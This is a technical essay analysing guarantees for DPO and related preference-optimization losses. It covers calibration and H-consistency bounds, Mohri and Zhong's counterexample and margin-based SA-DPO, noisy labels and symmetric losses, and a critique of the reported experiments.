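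An excess loss of 0.005 limits the shortfall in accuracy to $\sqrt{0.01}$, or 10 percentage points. The worst case is close to this bound. Suppose judges split 55 to 45 on every pair and the model has a tiny margin in the wrong direction on all of them. Its loss is 0.693 and the minimum is 0.688, so the excess is 0.005. Its accuracy is 45 percent, 10 points below the best possible 55 percent.

When judges' preferences are clearer, a given excess loss permits fewer wrong rankings. If judges split 70 to 30 on every pair, each misranked pair has an excess loss of at least 0.082. With an average excess of 0.005, the model can then misrank at most 6 percent of the pairs, which lowers its accuracy by at most 2.4 points. If we don't know how the judges split, the average excess must be no more than 0.00005 to guarantee an accuracy shortfall of at most one point.

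The excess is also hard to measure, because $\mathcal{L}^*$ depends on how much judges disagree. It is 0.611 if they split 70 to 30 on every pair and zero if they are unanimous. A loss of 0.62 is excellent in the first case and poor in the second, and we can't tell which case applies from a dataset with one verdict per pair. Some of the excess may also be impossible to remove, because DPO's margin is a difference of two scores and some patterns of preference do not fit any set of scores. Wills and colleagues quantify this misfit as "triangle-curl".

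### What this accuracy measures

Wills and colleagues call $P$ the contextual preference accuracy. For DPO, it is the share of judgments in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, with ties counted as half. This happens when training has raised the preferred response's odds against the other response, relative to the reference model. Wills and colleagues caution that a high accuracy does not establish that the model generates better text, since the worse response can still be the more probable one and both responses can lose probability.

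Chen and colleagues proved that the trained model gives the preferred response at least as high a probability as the rejected one exactly when its DPO loss on the pair is at most $\log(1+e^{-\beta c})$. Here $c = \log\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)\big)$ is the reference model's log-ratio in favor of the rejected response. If $\beta = 0.1$ and $c = 40$, which is an average log-probability gap of 0.4 per token between two 100-token responses, the loss has to fall to 0.018 to meet this condition. Contextual preference accuracy counts the same pair as correct as soon as the loss drops below 0.693.

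Chen and colleagues saw the effect when they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO. At the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected the raw ranking of fewer than 10 percent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly, even though the loss and the implicit-reward margin had improved throughout. Several public preference-tuned models from 2023 and early 2024 ranked fewer than 60 percent of pairs correctly by probability. These figures are consistent with the calibration inequality, which concerns only the ranking by implicit reward.

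### A counterexample with one pair

Mohri and Zhong ask for a guarantee relative to the models that training can actually produce. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be that class of scoring functions. An $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound has the form

$$\mathcal{R}(h) - \mathcal{R}^*(\mathcal{H}) + \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \Gamma\big(\mathcal{R}_\Phi(h) - \mathcal{R}_\Phi^*(\mathcal{H}) + \mathcal{M}_\Phi(\mathcal{H})\big)$$

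for every $h$ in the class. $\mathcal{R}$ is the expected share of misranked pairs, $\mathcal{R}_\Phi$ is the expected surrogate loss, and a star marks the best value within the class. The bound is useful if $\Gamma$ shrinks to zero along with its argument.

The terms $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{M}_\Phi$ are minimizability gaps. They measure how much higher the best achievable loss is when a single function in $\mathcal{H}$ has to handle all pairs than when the best function can be chosen separately for each pair. If $\mathcal{H}$ contains all functions, both gaps are zero, and the bound becomes an ordinary excess-risk bound like the one from Wills and colleagues.

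The negative theorem makes three assumptions about the function class. The class contains the function that scores everything zero. It is regular, meaning that for any pair and either order, some function in the class ranks the pair in that order. It is also equicontinuous in a special sense: for every $\epsilon > 0$, there are a prompt and two different responses to which *every* function in the class gives scores less than $\epsilon$ apart. Under these assumptions, any $\Gamma$ that is non-decreasing, continuous at zero and valid for all distributions must satisfy $\Gamma(t) \ge 1$ for all $t \ge 0$, which makes the bound uninformative because an error share never exceeds one.

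The proof puts all the data on one pair. Take $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a pair that no function in the class can separate by that much. Suppose every judge prefers the second response. By regularity, some function in the class ranks the pair correctly, so the best error in the class is 0. The zero function scores the two responses equally. Mohri and Zhong count a tie as ranking the first response higher, so the zero function's error is 1.

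The zero function has the worst possible error, but its logistic loss is within 0.005 of the best in its class. Its loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$, and the best function in the class has a margin below 0.01, so its loss is above $\log(1+e^{-0.01}) \approx 0.688$. As $\epsilon$ shrinks to zero, the excess loss does too, but the error stays at 1, so $\Gamma(0)$ must be at least 1. The same argument works for any non-increasing surrogate that is continuous at zero, including the hinge and exponential losses.

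In DPO, the zero function is the reference model, because every implicit reward is zero before training. On this one-pair distribution, an untrained model already has nearly the lowest loss in its class.

The convention for ties may look like a trick, but the result does not need it. Regularity also supplies a function that strictly prefers the wrong response and another that strictly prefers the right one. Their margins lie between −0.01 and 0.01, so their losses differ by at most

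$$\log(1+e^{0.01}) - \log(1+e^{-0.01}) = 0.01.$$

One has an error of 1 and the other an error of 0, however ties are treated. If ties received half credit, the original proof, which uses the zero function, would give only $\Gamma(t) \ge \tfrac12$. *Ranking with Abstention* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) obtained that constant for bipartite ranking, where the aim is to rank positively labelled items above negatively labelled ones.

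### Two baselines for the same loss

The one-pair example satisfies both theorems.

| | Zero function | Best in the class | Best of all functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 0.693 | just above 0.688 | 0 |
| Error | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The zero function's excess loss is at most 0.005 relative to the class, but 0.693 relative to all functions, because an unrestricted function could give this pair a very large margin. With the larger figure, the calibration inequality allows an accuracy shortfall of up to $\sqrt{2 \times 0.693} \approx 1.18$. This exceeds the full range of accuracy, so a wrong ranking does not violate the inequality.

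In general, the excess over all functions is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}^* = \big[\mathcal{L}(f) - \mathcal{L}^*_{\mathcal{H}}\big] + \big[\mathcal{L}^*_{\mathcal{H}} - \mathcal{L}^*\big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}^*_{\mathcal{H}}$ is the lowest loss in the class. Better optimization reduces only the first bracket. If the second is 0.02, the calibration inequality cannot guarantee a shortfall below 20 points, however long training runs. Mohri and Zhong's example makes the second bracket nearly the entire loss.

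The theorem is a worst-case result because it allows the data to consist entirely of the pair that least suits the class. If such pairs make up 1 percent of a realistic dataset, they can add at most one percentage point to the error.

The best model in a class can mislead even without near-ties. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies the case where no model in the class can express the true rewards. DPO then finds the closest rewards that the class can express, where "closest" depends on how often each pair appears in the data.

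In their example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 1. A model with a single parameter $\theta$ gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and 1, and the reference model has $\theta = 0$. If nearly all comparisons are between B and C, DPO raises $\theta$ to favor B, which makes A, the best response, the least likely. With $\beta = 10$, the average reward falls from 2.00 to about 1.97, and unlimited data without labeling errors would not prevent this.

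That model still ranks most of the pairs in its data correctly, but with other data it fails even at this. Suppose 60 percent of the comparisons are between B and C, and 40 percent between A and B. A positive $\theta$ goes against the majority of judges only on A and B, and a negative $\theta$ only on B and C, so a positive $\theta$ is correct on more of the comparisons. The logistic loss is nevertheless lowest at a negative $\theta$, with $\beta\theta \approx -0.08$, because $\theta$ moves the margin between A and B twice as fast as the margin between B and C.

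This model has the lowest loss in its class, but another model in the class would rank more pairs correctly. Its loss is 0.109 above the minimum over all functions. The calibration inequality therefore allows its ranking accuracy to fall up to 47 percentage points below the best possible, and the actual shortfall is 28 points. In an $\mathcal{H}$-consistency bound, the minimizability gap $\mathcal{M}_\Phi$ accounts for the 0.109.

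### What a loss near zero guarantees

In their abstract, Mohri and Zhong state that minimizing the surrogate loss "to zero" can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high. Read literally, this is wrong for the logistic loss. A misranked or tied pair has a margin of zero or less, so its loss is at least $\log 2$. Averaging over pairs gives

$$\text{share of pairs misranked} \;\le\; \frac{\text{average logistic loss}}{\log 2}.$$

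An average loss of 0.01 therefore means that the model misranks at most 1.4 percent of judgments. Mohri and Zhong's paper contains a more general inequality that reduces to this one when the required margin is zero. In their counterexample, the loss never falls below 0.688. Its excess over the best loss in the class does go to zero, and the claim in the abstract holds only in that sense.

Other surrogates have similar bounds if they are positive at a margin of zero. The hinge loss $\max(0, 1-u)$ is at least 1 on every misranked pair. Without the offset of 1, the loss becomes $\max(0,-u)$, which is zero for a model that gives every response the same score.

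The log 2 bound needs no assumption about the model class, but it is weak when judges disagree. If they split 70 to 30 on every pair, the lowest possible loss is 0.611. At that loss, the bound guarantees only that the error is at most 88 percent, while the true error is 30 percent. The calibration inequality gives a much tighter bound in such cases because it subtracts the unavoidable loss. Both bounds concern the expected loss on new pairs. A loss near zero on the training data guarantees correct rankings only for the training pairs.

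### Do language models satisfy the assumptions?

Mohri and Zhong's equicontinuity condition requires a pair that every model in the class scores almost equally. They argue that language models satisfy this condition because they are continuous functions in a high-dimensional space, and they give near-synonymous responses as an example. However, the continuity of each model does not guarantee that such a pair exists.

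In the earlier theorem by Mao and colleagues, the inputs are points in a continuous space, so some pairs of inputs are arbitrarily close together. If the class consists of linear functions with weights of norm at most $W$, any two inputs less than $\epsilon/W$ apart have scores less than $\epsilon$ apart. The same reasoning applies to neural networks that share a limit on how steeply their output can change.

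The theorem as stated does not apply to a language model with a limited context, because regularity and equicontinuity cannot both hold for such a model. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, there are finitely many combinations of a prompt and two responses. Regularity implies that for each combination, some model in the class separates the two responses by more than zero. Take the largest separation the class can achieve on each combination, and let $\epsilon_0$ be the smallest of these values. A minimum of finitely many positive numbers is positive, so equicontinuity fails for every $\epsilon$ below $\epsilon_0$.

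A weaker version still holds. If $\epsilon_0$ is tiny, one pair can have an error of 1 at an excess loss of about $\epsilon_0/2$, so a guarantee for all distributions would start only below that level. The guarantee's practical value therefore depends on how small $\epsilon_0$ is.

Several findings suggest that it need not be small. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that standard transformers with random initial weights almost surely give different prompts different final internal states, and that any finite number of gradient steps preserves this. They also found no two prompts with the same state in billions of comparisons on six language models. Many reward models compute the score as a linear function of that state. If two states differ, some linear function gives them different scores, and doubling its weights doubles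 the difference, so only a limit on the weights can keep every model's scores close together. Elsewhere in their paper, Mohri and Zhong describe language models as having "unbounded logits", which fits poorly with equicontinuity.

Responses with nearly the same meaning do not automatically get nearly equal scores either. To make reward models score paraphrases alike, *reWordBench* (2025) adds a penalty on the squared difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. Mohri and Zhong tested Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, on 100 pairs of almost identical texts. Ordinary DPO reached a margin of about 1.70, while a variant whose offset grows with the difference in meaning reached 6.32. Mohri and Zhong interpret DPO's result as stalled training, but a margin of 1.70 is far from the near-zero separation that their proof requires.

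*Transformers need glasses!* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence on the other side. It proves that if information about token positions fades with distance, the final states of a long sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated get ever closer as the length grows. The states can differ, as in the theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues, but still be so close that the low-precision arithmetic common in language models can erase the difference. In a related test, Barbero and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 a row of ones that ended in a zero and asked for the last element. It began to answer "one" at a length of about 300.

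Pairs that differ only in one repeated token should be rare in preference data. If rounding gives both responses in such a pair the same score in every model of the class, no model in the class can rank them, so regularity fails instead.

Even for continuous inputs, close pairs may matter little in practice. Mao and colleagues trained an image network to rank pairs of small photographs by category number, and it misranked 8.33 percent of them. They then had it skip pairs whose similarity exceeded a threshold, with a penalty of 0.1 for each skipped pair. The best threshold reduced the average loss to 8.25 percent, a change smaller than the variation between runs.

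### A guarantee for finite, separable data

Mohri and Zhong also prove that driving the DPO loss to zero drives the ranking error to zero under three conditions. First, the distribution covers a finite set of pairs. Second, every label is certain, and the labels do not contradict each other. Third, the model class contains a model that gives every preferred response a higher logit $z(x,y)$ than its rival, where $\pi(y \mid x) \propto e^{z(x,y)}$, as well as every model obtained by multiplying these logits by a positive number.

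The proof scales up the model that ranks everything correctly. Let $\delta$ be its smallest logit gap between a preferred response and its rival. After multiplication by $\alpha$, the margin in implicit reward on each pair is at least

$$\beta\left(\alpha\,\delta - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

The reference term is fixed, so all margins grow without limit as $\alpha$ increases, and the loss approaches zero. Equicontinuity fails here because a class that allows unlimited scaling can make the gap arbitrarily large for any pair it ranks strictly.

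A misranked pair has a loss of at least $\log 2$, so with $n$ equally likely pairs, a single misranked pair makes the average loss at least $(\log 2)/n$. If the average loss is below that value, every pair is ranked correctly. For 10,000 pairs, the threshold is about 0.00007.

The theorem's conditions are restrictive. If two judges disagree on a pair, its average loss cannot fall below $\log 2$, so the total cannot reach zero. The scaling condition suits a reward model with a linear last layer better than a language model. A language model turns logits into probabilities separately at each token, so multiplying its token logits by $\alpha$ does not multiply the logit of a whole response by $\alpha$. The finite set must also include every pair whose ranking matters. The theorem guarantees nothing about new prompts if the set contains only the training pairs, and including all possible texts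 up to some length makes $n$ so large that no training run could reach the threshold.

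## Does adding a margin strengthen the guarantee?

Mohri and Zhong respond to their negative theorem by requiring a margin. They prove a strong guarantee for classes in which every model's scores for any two responses differ by at least that margin, but no realistic language model belongs to such a class. They then add the margin to the loss as an offset. The resulting bound holds for every model, but it is uninformative for the near-ties that led them to propose a margin.

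### Models that keep all scores apart

Suppose that every function in the class $\mathcal{H}$ gives any two different responses to a prompt scores at least $\gamma$ apart. Suppose also that for each pair, some function in the class has a margin of exactly $\gamma$ and another has a margin of exactly $-\gamma$. For the logistic loss $\Phi(u) = \log(1+e^{-\beta u})$, where $u$ is the margin before multiplication by $\beta$, Mohri and Zhong prove that

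$$\mathcal{R}(h) - \mathcal{R}^*(\mathcal{H}) + \mathcal{M}(\mathcal{H}) \;\le\; \frac{1}{\beta\gamma}\Big(\mathcal{R}_\Phi(h) - \mathcal{R}_\Phi^*(\mathcal{H}) + \mathcal{M}_\Phi(\mathcal{H})\Big).$$

As before, $\mathcal{R}$ is the share of misranked pairs, $\mathcal{R}_\Phi$ is the expected loss, a star marks the best value in the class, and the $\mathcal{M}$ terms are the minimizability gaps.

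The proof compares losses on a single pair. Let a share $\eta$ of judges, more than half, prefer $y$. A function that misranks the pair has a margin of $-\gamma$ or less, and among these margins $-\gamma$ has the lowest expected loss. Moving from $-\gamma$ to $\gamma$ lowers the expected loss by

$$(2\eta-1)\big[\Phi(-\gamma)-\Phi(\gamma)\big] = (2\eta-1)\,\beta\gamma$$

and lowers the error by $2\eta-1$. Each point of excess error therefore costs at least $\beta\gamma$ points of excess loss.

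With $\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 20$ and both gaps at zero, an excess loss of 0.005 implies an excess error of at most 0.25 percentage points. For the same excess loss over all functions, the calibration inequality gives a bound of 10 points. That bound is looser because its worst case is a pair with a tiny margin in the wrong direction, and no function in this class has such a margin.

The condition is very demanding. A model might prefer the short answer when the prompt asks for brevity and the long answer when it asks for detail. If the prompt could change smoothly from one request to the other, a continuous score difference would go from at least $\gamma$ to at most $-\gamma$ and pass through zero on the way, which breaks the condition. Mohri and Zhong conclude that the theorem strictly covers only models whose preferences never change with the prompt and models with jumps in their scores.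 As examples of models with jumps, they mention decision trees and networks that round scores to multiples of $\gamma$, though rounding works only if no two responses end up with the same score.

Because prompts are discrete text, a language model could in principle jump from one preference to the other, but it has too many possible responses to keep every pair of scores at least $\gamma$ apart. If $N$ responses all have scores at least $\gamma$ apart, the highest score exceeds the lowest by at least $(N-1)\gamma$. The 209 billion strings of eight letters would need scores spanning about 209 billion times $\gamma$, and ordinary responses are much longer. DPO also starts outside the class, because every implicit reward is zero before training.

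### An offset in the loss

Mohri and Zhong therefore stop restricting the class and shift the loss. A pair with margin $u$ now costs $\Phi(u-\gamma)$, written $\Phi_\gamma(u)$, so $\gamma$ becomes an offset like the constant ones in SimPO and SLiC-HF. To state their bound, take the lowest error that any function in the class reaches on each pair and let $e$ be the average over pairs. Let $\ell_\gamma$ be the same average for the shifted loss. For any non-increasing penalty that is positive at $-\gamma$, Mohri and Zhong prove that

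$$\mathcal{R}(h) - e \;\le\; \frac{\mathcal{R}_{\Phi_\gamma}(h) - \ell_\gamma}{\Phi(-\gamma)} + \mathcal{A}_\gamma(\mathcal{H}), \qquad \mathcal{A}_\gamma(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{\ell_\gamma}{\Phi(-\gamma)} - e.$$

The left side is the same quantity as in the previous bound, because the best error in the class minus its minimizability gap is $e$. The term $\mathcal{A}_\gamma(\mathcal{H})$ is the margin approximation gap, which is large when the class can rank pairs correctly but not by the required margin.

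Most of this bound cancels. Putting in the definition of the approximation gap makes both $e$ and $\ell_\gamma$ drop out:

$$\mathcal{R}(h) \;\le\; \frac{\mathcal{R}_{\Phi_\gamma}(h)}{\Phi(-\gamma)}.$$

Mohri and Zhong also state this short form, which doesn't involve the model class or the best model in it. It holds because a misranked pair has a shifted loss of at least $\Phi(-\gamma)$, so the share of misranked pairs is at most the average loss divided by $\Phi(-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0$, it is the $\log 2$ bound that plain DPO already has.

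The offset changes little in the negative theorem's example. All the data lie on one pair, every judge prefers the same response, and no function in the class separates the two responses by as much as 0.01. Some function ranks the pair correctly, so $e = 0$. With $\beta = 1$, the approximation gap is at least 0.993 for an offset of 0, 0.994 for 1, and 0.998 for 5. As the largest possible separation shrinks to zero, the gap approaches 1 for every offset, so the bound allows an error of nearly 100 percent even for a model that ranks the pair correctly.

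No proof can establish the guarantee for the shifted loss, because the negative theorem applies to that loss too. The theorem's proof requires only that the surrogate be non-increasing and continuous, and shifting a function horizontally preserves both properties.

### Is a margin necessary?

In a lay summary of their paper, Mohri and Zhong call the gap "mathematically necessary", and the paper's list of contributions cites the shifted bound as the proof. But that bound is an upper limit on the error of a model trained with an offset. It could show that an offset is sufficient for some guarantee, but it doesn't apply to models trained without one, so it can't show that an offset is necessary.

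Some guarantees hold without an offset. The calibration inequality that Wills and colleagues apply to DPO uses the plain logistic loss and compares the model with all functions. Mohri and Zhong's own theorem for finite, separable data also uses the plain DPO loss.

Mao and colleagues obtained a third kind, relative to a restricted class, by changing what counts as an error. As in their test with photographs, the learner skips any pair whose inputs lie within a distance $d$ of each other, at a fixed cost. The remaining pairs are far enough apart for the class to separate. If $t$ is the excess surrogate loss including its minimizability gap, and the class consists of linear functions with weights of norm at most $W$, the corresponding excess in the abstention loss is at most

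$$\frac{t}{\min(Wd,\,1)} \;\text{ for the hinge loss}, \qquad \max\!\left(\sqrt{2t},\; 2\,\frac{e^{2Wd}+1}{e^{2Wd}-1}\,t\right) \;\text{ for the exponential loss } e^{-u}.$$

The product $Wd$ is the largest score difference the class allows between two inputs at distance $d$. With $Wd = 0.5$ and $t = 0.005$, the limits are 1 percentage point for the hinge loss and 10 percentage points for the exponential loss.

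Mao and colleagues' guarantee does not require an offset in the loss. The hinge loss here, $\max(0, 1-u)$, has an offset of 1 built in, but the guarantee holds for the exponential loss too. Shifting the exponential loss by $\gamma$ only multiplies it by $e^\gamma$, so the same models minimize it and the factor cancels from the bound. Mohri and Zhong prove this cancellation and conclude that offsets are ineffective for exponential losses.

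This kind of guarantee requires a model class that can separate every pair that counts by some minimum amount. An offset pushes the model toward that separation but cannot produce it if no model in the class achieves it.

### How the offset changes the bound

We can still ask which offset gives the tightest bound for a trained model. For example, a model with a margin of −1 on 10 percent of pairs and 3 on the other 90 percent has a true error of 0.10. The table shows how much each group contributes to $\mathcal{R}_{\Phi_\gamma}(h)/\Phi(-\gamma)$ under the logistic loss with $\beta = 1$, rounded to three places.

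| Offset | Misranked pairs | Correct pairs | Bound on the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.189 | 0.063 | 0.253 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.087 | 0.249 |
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.133 | 0.276 |
| 5 | 0.120 | 0.382 | 0.502 |

A larger offset reduces how much each misranked pair adds to the bound. Each one counts for $\Phi(-1-\gamma)/\Phi(-\gamma)$ errors, a ratio that falls towards 1 because the extra shortfall of 1 matters less when the offset is large. But the correct pairs add more to the bound as the offset grows. Once it exceeds their margin of 3, the loss counts them as failures, and their ratio rises towards 1. The best offset for this model is between 0.6 and 0.7 and gives a bound of 0.247, barely better than the 0.253 from plain DPO's loss.

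An offset helps more when the scores are large. Multiplying all the scores by 3 changes the margins to −3 and 9 but leaves the ranking and the true error the same. The bound at offset 0 rises to 0.440 because the misranked pairs now have a larger loss, while the bound at offset 4 is 0.176. Relatedly, Mohri and Zhong prove that the approximation gap vanishes if the class can rank every pair correctly and scale its scores without limit. They argue that language models nearly meet these conditions.

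The case requires unanimous judges, however. Disagreement puts a floor under the bound for any convex penalty, whatever the offset. Convexity gives

$$\Phi(u-\gamma) + \Phi(-u-\gamma) \;\ge\; 2\,\Phi(-\gamma).$$

If a share $m$ of judges disagrees with the majority on a pair, the expected loss on that pair is at least $m$ times the left-hand side, so the pair adds at least $2m$ to the bound. When judges split 70 to 30 on every pair, the bound is at least 60 percent, twice the 30 percent error of the best possible ranking. Larger scores or a different offset cannot lower this minimum. The calibration inequality has no such minimum.

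### When scores have a limited range

Mohri and Zhong use the short form of the bound to rank loss functions. Suppose no function in the class can produce a margin above $K$. The margin-capacity profile is

$$\rho_\Phi(\gamma, K) = \frac{\Phi(K-\gamma)}{\Phi(-\gamma)},$$

which is the bound for a model that ranks every pair correctly with the largest margin it can produce. Its true error is zero, so a lower profile means a tighter bound. They compare the logistic loss with the polynomial hinge losses $\max(0, 1-u)^k$, where $k=2$ is the squared hinge and $k=3$ the cubic hinge. For an offset above $K$, the polynomial losses have the profile

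$$\rho_k(\gamma, K) = \left(1 - \frac{K}{1+\gamma}\right)^k,$$

and the logistic loss has a profile of roughly $1 - K/\gamma$ when the offset is large. The next table gives exact values for $K = 1$ and $\beta = 1$.

| Offset | Cubic hinge | Squared hinge | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

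The cubic hinge is never worse than the squared hinge, and both are better than the logistic loss in every row. This is because a correctly ranked pair contributes a ratio below 1, which shrinks when raised to a higher power. Mohri and Zhong conclude that losses with heavier tails, which grow faster on badly misranked pairs, give better guarantees to models with limited capacity. They place IPO's squared loss at about the level of the squared hinge.

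The table does not support another of Mohri and Zhong's conclusions, that heavy tails make large offsets acceptable. Under their formulas, with $K$ fixed, every profile rises towards 1 as the offset grows, and the lowest value in each column is at offset 0. They instead describe the profiles as decaying when the offset grows, like $1/\gamma$ for the logistic loss and $1/\gamma^3$ for the cubic hinge. They also criticize bounded losses, which level off on badly misranked pairs, because the profile of a bounded loss tends to 1, but the profile of the cubic hinge does too.

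Their formula for the best offset under the logistic loss points the same way. It is approximately

$$\gamma^* \approx K + \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\epsilon}{\beta K},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model's excess shifted loss. For $K = 5$, $\beta = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, it gives −1.2, which is outside the range where the approximation is accurate. Minimizing the bound directly gives an offset of about 0.8, far below the capacity of 5, and lowers the bound only from 0.024 to 0.021.

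### What mislabelled pairs cost

The profile assumes that the model agrees with every label, but real labels contain mistakes. Even a model that judges quality perfectly has a negative margin on each mislabelled pair. These pairs have ratios above 1, which are enlarged by the same power that shrinks ratios below 1. At an offset of 2, a pair with a margin of −1 contributes $(4/3)^3 = 2.37$ to the bound under the cubic hinge and 1.43 under the logistic loss.

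Suppose a model with $K = 1$ gives every truly better response a margin of 1, so that a mislabelled pair has a margin of −1. At an offset of 2, the cubic hinge then gives a tighter bound than the logistic loss only if fewer than about 26 percent of the labels are wrong. Estimates for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human judgments on chatbot responses, lie around or above that level. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25 percent of HH-RLHF labels that conflicted with a trained reward model, and DPO on the resulting labels improved the starting model more than DPO on the originals. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 125,334 of 321,600 labels, or 39 percent. Both figures come from automatic methods that can mistake a hard case for an error. At 39 percent, the bound is 0.94 under the logistic loss and 1.11 under the cubic hinge, and the latter is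 uninformative because a share cannot exceed 1.

Mislabelled pairs also affect training more under a heavy-tailed loss, because it puts much more of its gradient on the labels that look most doubtful given the model's scores. At an offset of 2, the cubic hinge is four times as steep at a margin of −1 as at a margin of 1, while the logistic loss is 1.3 times as steep.

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, recommend the opposite kind of loss. They use symmetric losses, for which $\ell(u) + \ell(-u)$ is a constant $C$. If a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped at random, the expected loss on a pair becomes

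$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\,\ell(-u) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(u) + \varepsilon\, C.$$

The noise only rescales the loss and adds a constant, so the same model minimizes the loss with or without noise, as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. The sigmoid loss $1/(1+e^{u})$ and the ramp loss, which are both symmetric, are also bounded, so a mislabelled pair can add only a limited amount to the total loss.

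They first tested this on pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit counts as better. With 40 percent of 10,000 training labels flipped, test accuracy was 58.3 percent for the logistic loss, 57.6 for the hinge, 68.8 for the sigmoid and 70.8 for the ramp. They then tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset with AI-generated ratings. As the share of flipped labels rose from 0 to 40 percent, the win rate against reference responses fell from 60.3 to 55.5 percent with DPO and from 63.3 to 60.7 percent with the sigmoid loss. On HH-RLHF with 40 percent of labels flipped, the ramp loss did almost the same as DPO (79.7 against 79.6), while the sigmoid loss reached 82.1.

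Nishimori and colleagues did not test a cubic hinge, and they flipped labels at random, whereas real annotators err more often when responses are similar. Still, their results are evidence against choosing a loss by its margin-capacity profile alone. Bounded losses can also give tighter bounds when nothing limits the size of the scores. For the model with margins of −3 and 9, an offset of 4 gives a bound of 0.108 with the sigmoid loss and 0.176 with the logistic loss, while the true error is 0.10.

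### An offset that follows meaning

A constant offset demands the same separation from two near-synonyms as from two unrelated answers. Mohri and Zhong argue that this forces a model to invent differences where none exist. Their structure-aware DPO, or SA-DPO, joins the other methods with adaptive offsets and ties the offset to the distance between the two responses:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) - \tau\,\Delta(y_w,y_l)\big).$$

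Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward and $\tau$ sets the scale. In the main experiments, $\Delta$ is one minus the cosine similarity of the responses' embeddings, which are vectors from a separate model that represent their meaning. With $\tau = 3.4$, a pair with $\Delta = 0.02$ has an offset of 0.07 and a pair with $\Delta = 0.5$ has an offset of 1.7. Mohri and Zhong also suggest edit distance for code, or the difference between the two responses' scores from a stronger reward model.

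SA-DPO has been compared with the structural support vector machine, whose offset is the task loss. But an embedding distance, one of SA-DPO's options for the offset, measures how different two responses are, even if they are equally good. Two good summaries with different emphases can be far apart, while "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" may be close together. Of SA-DPO's options, only the reward gap measures how much worse one response is, and ODPO's offset already does that.

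The theorem behind SA-DPO covers a different loss from the one SA-DPO minimizes. The theorem's loss divides each pair's shifted loss by $\Phi(-\tau\Delta)$, the loss of a tie on that pair, and SA-DPO's does not. With the offsets above and $\beta = 1$, this division gives a weight of 1.37 to the pair at distance 0.02 and 0.54 to the pair at distance 0.5, so the theorem's loss puts more emphasis on similar pairs.

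Without the weight, one has to divide the average loss by the smallest $\Phi(-\tau\Delta)$ in the data. If some pairs are nearly identical, that value is close to $\log 2$, the same divisor as for plain DPO. SA-DPO's loss then gives a looser bound than DPO's for a given model, because the offsets can only raise the loss. For the logistic loss, the coefficient of the uniform bound never exceeds $1/\log 2 \approx 1.44$, although Mohri and Zhong warn that near-identical pairs make it "explode".

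### What the experiments show

Mohri and Zhong ran two controlled tests and a larger evaluation. In the first test, the synonym test, DPO reached a margin of 1.70 on almost identical texts, and SA-DPO, with $\tau$ set to 5, reached 6.32. Training used LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Both margins are final training metrics, so they measure how far each loss pushed the training pairs apart and give no information about new pairs.

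The result is also odd because SA-DPO is meant to require less separation between near-synonyms, yet it separated them almost four times as far as DPO did. The offset doesn't easily explain the difference. If the margins are in units of implicit reward, the gradient of SA-DPO's logistic loss at 6.32 is as strong as DPO's at 1.70 only when the offset is 4.62. With $\tau = 5$, the distance would have to be 0.92, which is very large for almost identical texts. DPO's gradient at 1.70 is still 15 percent of its maximum, so longer training would have widened its margin too.

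The second controlled test compared loss functions on HH-RLHF. Accuracy was 71.6 percent with the logistic loss, 94.5 percent with the squared loss and 99.7 percent with the cubic hinge, which is the order the margin-capacity profile predicts. Mohri and Zhong trained with rank-8 LoRA for 550 steps at a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$. They list these settings in Appendix A but do not state there whether they measured accuracy on training pairs or new ones.

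The 99.7 percent figure is far more likely to be training accuracy. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, even a perfect judge of quality agrees with only about 75 percent of them, and other reward models trained on this dataset score far below 99.7 percent on new pairs. If so, the cubic hinge made the model fit nearly every label, including the wrong ones. That shows that a steep loss fits data quickly. It doesn't show better ranking, and with so many doubtful labels, such a close fit may be a sign of worse ranking.

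The test also does not isolate capacity as the theory defines it. The profile depends on $K$, the largest margin a model can produce. A low LoRA rank limits the kinds of change that training can make, but the added matrices can still grow and produce large margins. Steeper losses may also lead to larger steps at the same learning rate, depending on the optimizer.

The larger evaluation used UltraFeedback and DPO-Mix-7k, a smaller mixture of preference data from the company Argilla. For UltraFeedback, Mohri and Zhong tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 20,000 pairs with LoRA of rank 32. They chose SimPO's offset of 0.7 by searching on validation data and set $\tau$ to about 3.4 so that SA-DPO's offsets also averaged 0.7. Both methods used $\beta = 1$. They report that SA-DPO outperformed DPO and SimPO on both datasets.

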